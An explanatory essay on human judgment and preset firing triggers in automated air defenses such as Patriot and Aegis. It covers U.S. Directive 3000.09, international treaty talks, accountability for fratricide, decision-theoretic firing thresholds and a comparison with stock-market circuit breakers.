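The main U.S. rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, explains the latest changes clause by clause in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

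The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon can meet this requirement because it lets a person judge each target, even if its crew later switches to a mode in which nobody does. The directive also does not specify when people must exercise that judgment. Both a sailor who approves one launch and a captain who approved a doctrine statement months earlier have exercised judgment over the use of force.

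The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. A precise rule would be easier to enforce but could lead to deaths. If the directive required a person to approve each shot, no ship could use Auto-Special, even against a supersonic missile. The looser wording lets the Pentagon demand more human judgment over a drone that searches a whole province than over a gun that shoots at missiles near a ship. Its weakness is that the Pentagon both interprets "appropriate" and decides whether its own weapons meet that standard.

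Other clauses are more specific, and several address faults that contributed to past shootdowns:

- A weapon has to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. Otherwise it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
- The controls have to show clearly which actions the operator must take and which ones the system will take by itself. The Patriot officer who readied his launchers in 2003 lacked exactly this information, or had forgotten it.
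- The technology has to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". An image classifier will have trouble meeting this standard.
- Testing has to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt.

Scharre notes that the old directive required officials to "ensure" such performance, while the new one requires "sufficient confidence", which he calls softer. The new standard is at least more realistic, because it takes many error-free encounters to show that errors are rare.

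### Senior review, and the defenses that skip it

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive either review if the military need is urgent, according to Breaking Defense.

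The public cannot tell how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders do not know how many weapons the officials have examined or whether they have rejected any.

Most of the systems that defend ships and bases do not need this review at all. The directive exempts a supervised autonomous weapon that meets all of these conditions:

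- An operator supervises it.
- It selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people.
- It provides local defense against attacks that are time-critical or come in saturating numbers.
- It protects an installation with people in it or a platform with people on board.

The short warning times give the Pentagon a good reason for the exemption. An exempt weapon still goes through ordinary testing and procurement, and since 2023 its program office has had to document why it qualifies. But the exemption has three weaknesses.

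First, a crewed aircraft counts as materiel. Scharre lists aircraft, along with vehicles, rockets and missiles, among the objects that an exempt weapon may target. Limiting these systems to equipment keeps them from targeting soldiers on foot, but it didn't protect the three airmen whom Patriot batteries killed in 2003, nor would it protect passengers on an airliner that software misidentified as a missile.

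Second, senior officials review a type of weapon, but individual units set its triggers. Nobody at the Pentagon has to approve a doctrine statement that a crew writes before a deployment. Officials must repeat the review when a weapon's surroundings change, but only for weapons that were reviewed in the first place. An exempt battery could therefore move from an empty desert to a busy air corridor without any under secretary having to consider the difference. The directive does tell officials to watch for changes that call for more testing, but this is a weaker safeguard because the battery can keep operating in the meantime.

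Third, the 2023 revision widened the exemption. The old text required the weapon to be at the place it protected, where people could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new text allows networked defense from another location. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, and for these it drops the condition that the attack be time-critical or saturating. An automatic gun that protects an uncrewed boat can therefore be exempt from senior review even if the attackers are slow enough for a distant operator to approve every shot.

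Golden Dome, a national missile shield, fits the exemption less easily because it would protect a continent, while the exemption refers to "local defense" and "installations with personnel." The Pentagon could send it through senior review, read the exemption broadly, or use the waiver.

Labels can also hide what a weapon is able to do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use, though they are technically able to act fully autonomously. A commander or a new policy could lift such a restriction much faster than an engineer could add full autonomy to a weapon.

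### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

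Gallego also asked how the new version would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from attacking American troops by mistake. The 2023 text deals with this only indirectly, through its provisions on testing, controls and unintended engagements.

*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that the update change what counts as an autonomous weapon. Officials tend to apply the term to the drone or missile that delivers the strike. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data, chooses targets and assigns weapons to them makes the more important decision, so the directive should cover that software as a weapon too. The 2003 cases support this. The Patriot interceptor that hit the F/A-18 worked as intended, and the error lay in the track that radars and computers had produced before the launch. However, a broader definition could bring so much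 command software under review that officials would have to exempt much of it again. The added review could also conflict with CSIS's call for the military to experiment with autonomy faster.

Congress may write some of these rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense bill. The draft would

- turn the human-judgment test and the existing review process into law;
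- require ways to supervise a system, stop it and return to manual control;
- require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses;
- forbid the use of autonomy or AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

The records and the repository would matter most for preset triggers. When a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Reports of near misses would show how often a firing rule almost caused an accident, which investigators cannot learn from shootdowns alone. But the Arms Control Association reports that the draft gives an important role in testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still pressing Congress,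 in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include robust safeguards in the final bill.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its own safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association describes as "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

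The dispute raised the question of whether a supplier should be one of the layers that limit a weapon, although it did not concern the triggers of Aegis or Patriot, whose firing rules are decades older than such models. A defense contractor already shapes a trigger through the criteria it writes, but it normally has no say in how the customer uses the finished product.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected officials and the law should decide how a country fights. A commander cannot plan a defense around a model whose maker might object to a mission. CSIS similarly argues that the military should own the software that directs its drones, so that a company's chief executive's decisions cannot affect it.

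On the other side, "any lawful use" is a looser limit than it appears. No American law requires a person to approve each shot, and Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon was about to rewrite. A supplier that accepts the "any lawful use" term also accepts whatever the rewritten policy permits. The supplier may also know better than the government where its model is unreliable. That knowledge is useful even if the government makes the final decision, and a contract could require the supplier to disclose it without giving the supplier a veto.

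### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons in a 2021 position paper as weapons that a person activates and that later start a strike themselves when their sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". This definition describes a preset trigger almost exactly, and it covers a Phalanx in automatic mode.

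The Red Cross asks states to prohibit such weapons if nobody can sufficiently predict their effects or if they target people. For the rest, it recommends limits on the types of target, on how long, where and on what scale the weapons operate, and on the situations in which a force may use them, for example by allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and intervene in time.

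A gun that protects a warship on an empty sea could meet most of these conditions. A long-range battery beside a civilian air route would have difficulty meeting the condition on civilians, and timely intervention would be difficult in a six-second engagement. The proposal would thus restrict where and when commanders use automatic modes, which are the decisions over which people have the most real control. It would do less to prevent attacks on misidentified tracks, because the crew believes it is firing at a permitted target.

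In 2023 the president of the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but states have not done so. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

More than 100 states wanted new law, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), and seven of them proposed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Stop Killer Robots counted slightly fewer supporters at the conference's midpoint (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no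 legal obligations. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026).

Stanciuc and Bot Mutiny name Russia as the country that blocked a stronger mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including Russia and the United States. Both accounts may be right, since several governments could have opposed the stronger mandate while only Russia openly blocked it.

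For now, automatic air defenses fall under the general laws of war and each country's own policy. Those laws require commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take feasible precautions. They don't set a minimum time for a human to veto or a maximum time for a system to stay in automatic mode.

Leaders have also given looser assurances. Trump and President Xi Jinping of China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, although China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Even a written agreement with this wording would probably not affect preset triggers. A captain who activates an automatic mode in the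 morning is "involved" in a shot that the ship fires in the afternoon, so both countries could keep every system they have.

### Who answers for a wrong shot?

On one view, a commander who activates an automatic defense remains answerable if it shoots down an airliner, because activating it was an order. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, argues that people always control autonomous weapons, since they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He quotes the Air Force officer Joseph Chapa, who thinks that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". The loop includes several people if it begins when the crew writes its doctrine statement, but it may include none if it begins when the missile appears.

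Deveraux's complaint about Directive 3000.09 is that it explains how to get approval to develop a weapon but says little about employing one. He proposes rules in four areas:

- **Certification:** the people who plan for or use such weapons receive special training.
- **Authority:** a commander may launch once a trained staff has planned a lawful engagement, without asking unnecessarily high levels for permission.
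- **Restrictions:** planners work through a checklist of limits for each mission, in addition to general limits on targets and situations.
- **Accountability:** units report and investigate unintended engagements, possibly through a database like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents.

Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, develops a similar idea in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She starts from the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want in case they later cannot speak for themselves. In an advance control directive, a commander would set out beforehand what a system may do when events move too fast for a person to follow. An Aegis captain who approves a tested doctrine statement already does something close to this. The captain can spend weeks on the decision, consult lawyers and intelligence staff, and run simulations, none of which is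 possible in six seconds.

The medical comparison is limited because patients accept risks to themselves, while a commander's directive endangers pilots and passengers who have not agreed to it. A directive also helps only in situations the commander foresaw, and the crews in 2003 had not been told that a Tornado coming in to land could look like a missile.

The opposing view is that responsibility diminishes as more people share a decision. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials. Patriot's record offers some support for this view. Central Command took no disciplinary action over the F/A-18. By John Hawley's account, an Army board wanted to reprimand only one officer, who had not written the criteria or made automatic mode the Army's practice. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this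 position a "moral crumple zone" because he absorbs the blame for a failure he had little control over.

Automation alone cannot explain these outcomes, however. Investigators also called the captain of the Vincennes prudent, and he had ordered the shot himself.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what is right in each view. Suppose a returning aircraft has a 5 percent chance of matching an overbroad criterion and a 1 percent chance of a failed IFF set. Suppose also that the battery below has a 10 percent chance of lacking an outside picture of the traffic, and its crew has a 50 percent chance of not rechecking the label. If these faults are independent, the chance of all four together is one in 40,000 (0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5), or about one shootdown in the 41,000 sorties of the 2003 invasion.

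The faults of the engineer, the technician, the battalion staff and the crew were each harmless without the other three, but any one of the four could have prevented the shootdown alone. Each can therefore be fully answerable for the same death, however many others share responsibility, and this is the best reply to the claim that adding layers of people dilutes it.

Defenders of that claim can answer that people are to blame only for what they could reasonably have known. If the engineer never learned where the battery would go, and its commander could not see the criteria, then both may have acted reasonably even though the aircraft was lost. Criminal law seldom assigns blame in such cases either, because an honest misidentification is usually not a war crime. A state can compensate families even when no individual is at fault, though this does not help an air force work out which setting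 to change. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

The case for treating triggers as advance orders is stronger when the commander could have known what the order would do. A captain who activates a rule that the crew wrote and tested has little excuse if the system fires at an aircraft that fits the rule as written. A battery commander who inherits criteria from a contractor, with no data link and no list of friendly routes, has a much better excuse, and most of the blame belongs with those who sent the battery out that way. Investigators can separate the two cases only if someone recorded which criteria were active, who approved them, for how long, and what the crew knew about nearby traffic. With an exported system, those records may belong to two governments and a company, and none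 has to show them to the others' investigators unless the sales agreement requires it.

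## Where should the threshold be set?

An air defense system should fire when a track is likely enough to be hostile that holding fire would do more expected harm than shooting. That threshold depends on how much harm would come from shooting down a friendly aircraft and how much from letting an attack through. The more friendly aircraft there are in the sky, the more evidence it takes to reach the threshold. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile that Patriot engaged. A classifier that mistook one in a thousand of those flights for a missile would have been wrong in most of its alarms.

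### False alarms and misses

Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, deals with decisions when the evidence for two possibilities overlaps. Suppose software scores each track by how closely it resembles a missile. Missiles usually score higher than aircraft, but a diving jet may outscore a slow missile. Wherever the crew sets the threshold, some aircraft will score above it or some missiles below it.

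The scores in this table are invented. They follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and aircraft average 0.

| Average missile score | Threshold | Missiles missed | Aircraft classified as missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 1% | 24% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1% | 0.3% |

As long as missiles score 3 on average, raising the threshold reduces false alarms only by missing more missiles. Both errors become rare only when better information raises the missiles' average score to 5. Catching 99 percent of missiles while mistaking only one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile would require an average of about 6.

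In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan likewise treat accuracy and the choice of threshold as separate ways to improve a yes-or-no decision. Weiner and Rocklin, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, point out that a stronger signal relative to the noise reduces misses, which missile defense engineers call "leakage". A working data link could similarly have helped the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, by cutting its false alarms without making it miss more missiles.

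### The firing rule

Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, C_false the cost of shooting at a harmless object, and C_miss the cost of letting a real threat through. Assume for now that the interceptor always hits. Firing then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

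If firing at a friend and failing to fire at a real threat (a miss) are equally bad, the crew should fire when the probability that the target is hostile is above 50 percent. The threshold rises to 90 percent if hitting a friend is nine times worse, and falls to 10 percent if a miss is nine times worse. C_miss, the harm from a miss, should account for any defenses still to come. If a close-range gun would stop half of the missiles that get past the interceptors, C_miss halves, and a threshold of 50 percent rises to 67 percent.

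The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold how someone weighs the two errors. A commander who requires 90 percent certainty is implicitly treating a false alarm as nine times worse than a miss.

The rule works only if the probability is calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the tracks rated 70 percent likely to be hostile are hostile. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains, for medical tests, that users of a calibrated classifier know how to adjust its threshold when the harm from each kind of error or the base rate (the share of real cases) changes. A crew can't make this adjustment if its screen shows only the label "missile."

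Commanders can also send doubtful cases to a person. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) gives an example about heart failure in which the software decides "no" below 5 percent and "yes" from 80 percent, and a person reviews everything in between. Those cut-offs follow if a false alarm is five times as bad as a review and a missed case is 20 times as bad. Without review, the single threshold would be 20 percent.

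An air defense could similarly use automatic mode above the upper cut-off and semi-automatic mode in the middle band. But the formulas assume the reviewer never makes a mistake, and the Patriot crews of 2003 accepted false labels. Review also takes time that a crew may not have.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the Patriot software caught 99 percent of missiles and misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about nine true alarms and four false ones, so 68 percent of its alarms would be real. If it misclassified one sortie in 1,000, it would raise 41 false alarms, and the share of real ones would fall to 18 percent.

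These error rates are illustrative, since the Army has not published the real ones. The last column of the table applies the same rates to an invented barrage of 50 missiles with 50 friendly aircraft nearby.

| Friendly sorties misclassified | Alarms that are real, 2003 traffic | Alarms that are real, barrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 68% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 99% |
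| 1 in 10 | 0.2% | 91% |

A classifier that misidentifies one aircraft in ten would be tolerable in the barrage but useless in the 2003 traffic over Iraq. For 90 percent of its alarms to be real there, a crew could accept only one false alarm in the whole campaign.

The calculation also understates the number of false alarms, because it gives each sortie only one chance to cause one. The Defense Science Board thought there were possibly millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If the batteries checked each sortie just 25 times, with an independent one in 10,000 chance of error each time, there would be about 100 false alarms, and only 8 percent of all alarms would be real. Real checks are not independent, since a jet with a broken IFF set answers none of the queries. Errors therefore affect fewer aircraft, but put each of those in more danger.

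Patriot's actual record looks better than this, with two of its eleven engagements against friendly aircraft, but that record leaves out the false tracks on which crews did not fire.

Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, illustrates the same effect with a hypothetical air cargo scanner. The scanner catches 90 of 100 bombs and wrongly flags 5 percent of 10,000 harmless items, so only 15 percent of its alarms are real. It looks good to a developer, but an operator finds that most of its alarms are false and may start ignoring them. Cazares cites a 1987 New York Times report that somebody on the USS Stark had turned off an audible radar alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him.

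She proposes sending only the flagged items through a second, better scanner. In her example, this leaves 88 real threats and 20 false alarms, so 81 percent of the final alarms are real. But the second check has to be able to catch the first one's mistakes, which the second Patriot battery failed to do before the F/A-18 shootdown.

A launch warning from a satellite or radar plane could help more. The ratio of 9 to 41,000 is an average over about 30 days. If each sortie lasted three hours, about 170 aircraft were in the air at any moment. Once another sensor confirms a launch, the battery is looking for one missile among 170 aircraft rather than one among 4,600. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this raises the chance that an alarm is real from 18 to 85 percent. But a false warning would make the crew just as confident, and every alarm would then be wrong because there would be no missile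 in the air.

### Waiting for another look

A radar observes a track more than once, so the decision can be treated as a sequential test. The mathematician Abraham Wald founded sequential testing, the theory of deciding when to stop collecting evidence, in the 1940s. After each observation, the tester updates the odds that a hypothesis is true. The tester accepts the hypothesis if the odds rise above an upper boundary, rejects it if they fall below a lower one, and otherwise keeps observing.

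Suppose a ship's crew expects one missile for every 100 harmless tracks, and each second brings a reading that is twice as likely from a missile as from an aircraft. The odds that the track is a missile double every second, so they pass 9 to 1, or 90 percent, after ten seconds. The crew has time for this if the missile is a subsonic sea-skimmer, which leaves 40 seconds. A supersonic one leaves only eight, and the crew would reach just 72 percent even if it spent all of them watching.

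Whether to wait depends on what the delay costs. Let *d* be the amount by which waiting lowers the chance of stopping a real missile, and suppose the next look will settle the track's identity for certain. Firing now risks (1 − *p*) × C_false, and waiting risks *p* × *d* × C_miss. The crew should therefore fire now only if

*p* > C_false / (C_false + *d* × C_miss).

If the two errors are equally costly and an interceptor fired in good time has a 90 percent chance of success, the thresholds are:

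| Waiting lowers the chance of interception by | Fire now if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 99% |
| 10 points | 91% |
| 50 points | 67% |
| 90 points (the last chance to fire) | 53% |

So the crew should demand near certainty while the missile is far away and accept more doubt as it gets closer. Real sensor looks are less informative than those in this example, so waiting is less valuable and every threshold except the last is lower. If the crew waits until an interceptor has only a 20 percent chance of success, the threshold rises back to 83 percent, because a shot that will probably miss a real missile may still kill a friendly pilot. An Aegis crew could approximate the falling threshold with two doctrine statements, a strict one for distant tracks and a looser one for close tracks.

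*Utility Maximizing Sequential Sensing Over a Finite Horizon* (2017) proves a similar result for the simpler problem of testing a single resource before deciding whether to use it. The upper and lower boundaries draw together as the deadline approaches. But the best boundary may not move steadily in one direction when an observer can claim an uncertain reward until it disappears at a random time. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under general assumptions, this boundary may rise and fall, or jump.

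They also show that the observer gains nothing by rejecting the reward early, and so should stop early only to accept it. An air defense crew therefore has no reason to dismiss a doubtful track for good while it can keep watching without taking attention from other tasks. In a saturation attack, however, a sailor who studies one track neglects the others.

How early to fire also depends on how much is gained by firing early. In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026), the reward is the same for any decision made before a hard deadline, and for one standard kind of data the best test never decides before the deadline. A ship's crew usually gains by intercepting early, because the debris stays farther away and there may be time for a second shot. Army Major Bill McKean described the same problem for ground troops in DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999). Their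 weapons could kill from farther away than they could tell friend from foe, but they lost their advantage if they waited until they were sure.

### Published methods for air defense

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, calculated thresholds for identifying aircraft in this way for a Pentagon air and missile defense office. He used four hypothetical sources of identification: IFF, automatic recognition of the aircraft type, visual sighting and reports over a data network. Together they can give 54 combinations of answers. For each combination he computed a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a hostile aircraft produces that combination than a friendly one does. Multiplying the initial odds that an aircraft is hostile by this ratio gives the new odds.

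If 90 percent of the traffic is friendly and each kind of error is as harmful as Ralston assumed, the system should declare a track hostile only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 81. The odds that a track is hostile start at 1 to 9, so this means requiring 90 percent certainty. On Ralston's figures, only two of the 54 combinations qualify. In both, the aircraft does not answer IFF, and the visual sighting and type recognition indicate an enemy. The network reports an enemy in one and nothing definite in the other. With this threshold, the system declares about 13 percent of hostile aircraft hostile, and wrongly declares 0.06 percent of friendly aircraft hostile.

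When friends make up 99 percent of the traffic, the required ratio rises to about 890. The strongest evidence these sensors can provide has a ratio of 270, so the policy with the lowest expected loss is never to declare anything hostile. Ralston thought this situation could arise after several days of a successful air campaign.

He then added three mediocre sources: whether the aircraft follows the agreed routes, where it took off, and whether it has done anything hostile. With the threshold set to catch half the enemy aircraft, the share of friendly aircraft declared hostile fell from about 1 percent to 0.2 percent. This improvement depends on his assumption that the sources fail independently.

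A commander who refuses to assign a numerical value to lives can set maximum error rates instead. Ralston tried a limit of 1 percent on each kind of misidentification and found that the system then often gave no identification.

He proposed his method for studying the rules in Aegis and Patriot, but does not report that either system used it. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) provides better evidence of practical use. Bodenmüller, who works for Airbus, describes a military identification standard that several naval and ground-based air defense systems already follow. The software starts from a "force mix ratio", its estimate of how common each kind of object is in the area, and updates this with sensor data. It then proposes the identity with the lowest expected loss, using a table that assigns a loss to each possible mistake.

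The system switches to a different loss table when the alert state rises from peace to tension, or when a track enters the ship's self-defense zone. This follows the logic of the firing rule, but the new table could change a track's label from "suspect" to "hostile" even though the sensors have found nothing new. An operator who sees only the label might take the change as fresh evidence. Bodenmüller prints the form of the table without the numbers, so outsiders cannot check the values as they can check a stock exchange's published threshold for halting trading.

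### Disputed costs and changing odds

The rule is very sensitive to how much harm is assigned to each kind of error, and people disagree about those values. Suppose a navy counted only lives and used the 37 deaths on the Stark as the harm from a miss. If the contact could be either a missile or an airliner like Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board, the ship should fire when the probability of a missile is above 89 percent. If the alternative to a missile was a friendly jet with a crew of two, the threshold would be 5 percent, and 19 of every 20 shots taken at that probability would hit friends. No air force would keep flying under that rule. Fratricide can also make pilots distrust their own side's defenses and lead allies to withdraw their bases, and there is no agreed figure for either harm.

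Ralston accepted that commanders would have to rely on subjective judgment when setting the threshold. Douer and Meyer add that the people who program a threshold into a weapon may value the errors differently from the people who operate it. Two armed services may also value them differently. For example, an army unit under missile attack might have thought the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot after the F/A-18 loss far too strict.

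The base rate is uncertain too, and the enemy can change it. Kish, Jacques and Pachter assume in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* that planners can get the numbers they need from the sensor's specification and intelligence on enemy forces. That is more plausible for parked vehicles than for an air attack whose timing the enemy chooses. In the mathematical model in *A Duel Involving False Targets*, the attacker can change the time of the attack as the defender uses up weapons on false targets. A threshold based on last week's traffic could therefore be wrong when the attack begins. An enemy who knows that the defense expects mostly friendly aircraft in one corridor also has a reason to send a missile down it.

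The same criteria cannot serve for both a missile barrage and a sky full of friendly aircraft. The required probability that a target is hostile may stay at, say, 90 percent, but the speeds and heights that indicate that probability differ between the two cases. A crew can use looser criteria for the direction missiles are coming from and stricter ones for the direction its own jets return from. If both come from the same direction, no threshold will separate them well, and the commander would do better to reroute the jets.

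## What do stock-market circuit breakers show about preset triggers?

When a stock-market circuit breaker is triggered, trading stops and people get time to think, whereas a weapon's automatic mode lets a ship fire without human approval. The closest military counterpart to a circuit breaker would be a rule that switches automatic mode off.

Stock-market circuit breakers and preset triggers in automated defense systems both depend on a threshold that somebody chose in advance. Exchanges publish their thresholds and record to the second when prices cross them, so researchers can study whether a threshold was set sensibly and whether knowing it changed people's behavior.

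### The American rules

Trading in all American shares and share options halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 percent triggers another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The first two thresholds can each halt trading only once a day, and they apply only before 3:25 p.m. so that the market can close normally at 4.

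The exchanges propose these rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, approves them. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) made the current thresholds permanent. The New York Stock Exchange had filed the proposal in July 2021, and the SEC received no comments on it. According to SEC records, the exchange expected the others to file matching rules, because a halt on one exchange would achieve little if trading moved to another.

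The designers of the circuit breakers also had to choose what to measure. A working group of exchanges and trading firms compared the S&P 500 with eight kinds of alternative, including funds that track the same companies and trade like a share. The group preferred an index because a burst of orders can distort the price of a single fund, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). On 21 December 2020, one such fund jumped from about $365 to $378 and fell back to $367.50 in less than a second. The index's weakness is that it depends on one company to calculate it. That company used three data centers but had no fully independent backup in 2021.

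### How the thresholds moved

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force, the Brady commission, concluded that markets had in effect halted because they could not handle the orders. It recommended planning halts in advance instead of leaving them to "chaos and system failure". The first circuit breakers followed a year later.

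| Year | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 Dow points (then 12%): 1 hour | 400 points (19%): 2 hours | None |
| 1996 | 250 points (by then 4.5%): 30 minutes | 400 points (7%): 1 hour | None |
| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%): 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%): 1 hour | None |
| 1998 | 10%: up to 1 hour | 20%: up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day | 30%: rest of the day |
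| 2012 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

The 250-point threshold did not change between 1988 and 1996, but share prices rose so much that a 250-point drop became a far smaller percentage fall. A firing rule can go out of date in the same way if, for example, an air force buys faster jets and nobody raises the speed threshold.

The exchanges raised the thresholds in January 1997, but the breaker still halted trading on 27 October, which most people in the industry considered an ordinary bad day. The Dow reached the first threshold at 2:36 p.m., down 4.54 percent. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed at 3:06, but the Dow reached the second threshold at 3:30 and the market closed for the rest of the day. The MWCB Working Group recounts the view at the time that the two thresholds were too close together, and that the prospect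 of an early close may have added to the selling after the first halt.

The exchanges then switched to percentage triggers, but set them so high that the breaker did not trip in the next emergency. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow lost about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Some shares briefly traded at one cent. Federal investigators later concluded that a program selling stock index futures, which are contracts on the future value of an index, had played a large part in the fall. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

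The fall stopped just short of the first threshold, 10 percent, but reaching it would not have halted trading, because under the 1998 rules that threshold expired at 2:30 p.m. A much simpler trigger did fire at about 2:45, when the futures exchange's software paused trading in the main S&P 500 contract for five seconds. Prices recovered soon afterward, which suggests that a very short pause can be enough when the problem is a lack of buyers rather than bad news.

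The 2012 revision lowered the thresholds, extended the hours and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500. The MWCB Working Group says the triggers had alternated between wide and narrow over their history, and that the exchanges in effect chose a middle point in 2012.

### Single-stock halts and 24 August 2015

After the flash crash, the exchanges also introduced breakers for individual stocks. In the version they still use, each stock has a moving price band, often 5 or 10 percent above and below its average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

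On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, these bands halted trading nearly 1,300 times in more than 470 American stocks and funds. The market as a whole never came within a percentage point of its 7 percent threshold. To price a fund, a trader needs the prices of the shares it holds. Many of those prices were missing, so some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Each pause was reasonable for the stock concerned, but together the pauses caused a problem that nobody had designed the triggers to handle.

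Two of the inputs were also poor. When a stock opened without a trade, its band started from the midpoint between the first offers to buy and to sell, which in a panic can be far from any realistic price. The exchanges later switched to the previous night's close. The S&P 500 lagged because it was calculated from prices on each stock's home exchange, and a stock that had not yet opened there was still counted at Friday's price. The index company later began using prices from all exchanges.

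### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide breaker did not trip again until the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when it halted trading at the first threshold four times in ten days.

| Date | Fall reached 7% | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

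The circuit breakers halted trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds on time, and the exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that had gone through after the halts. Each time, officials from the exchanges and regulators were already on a conference call because they could see the market approaching the threshold.

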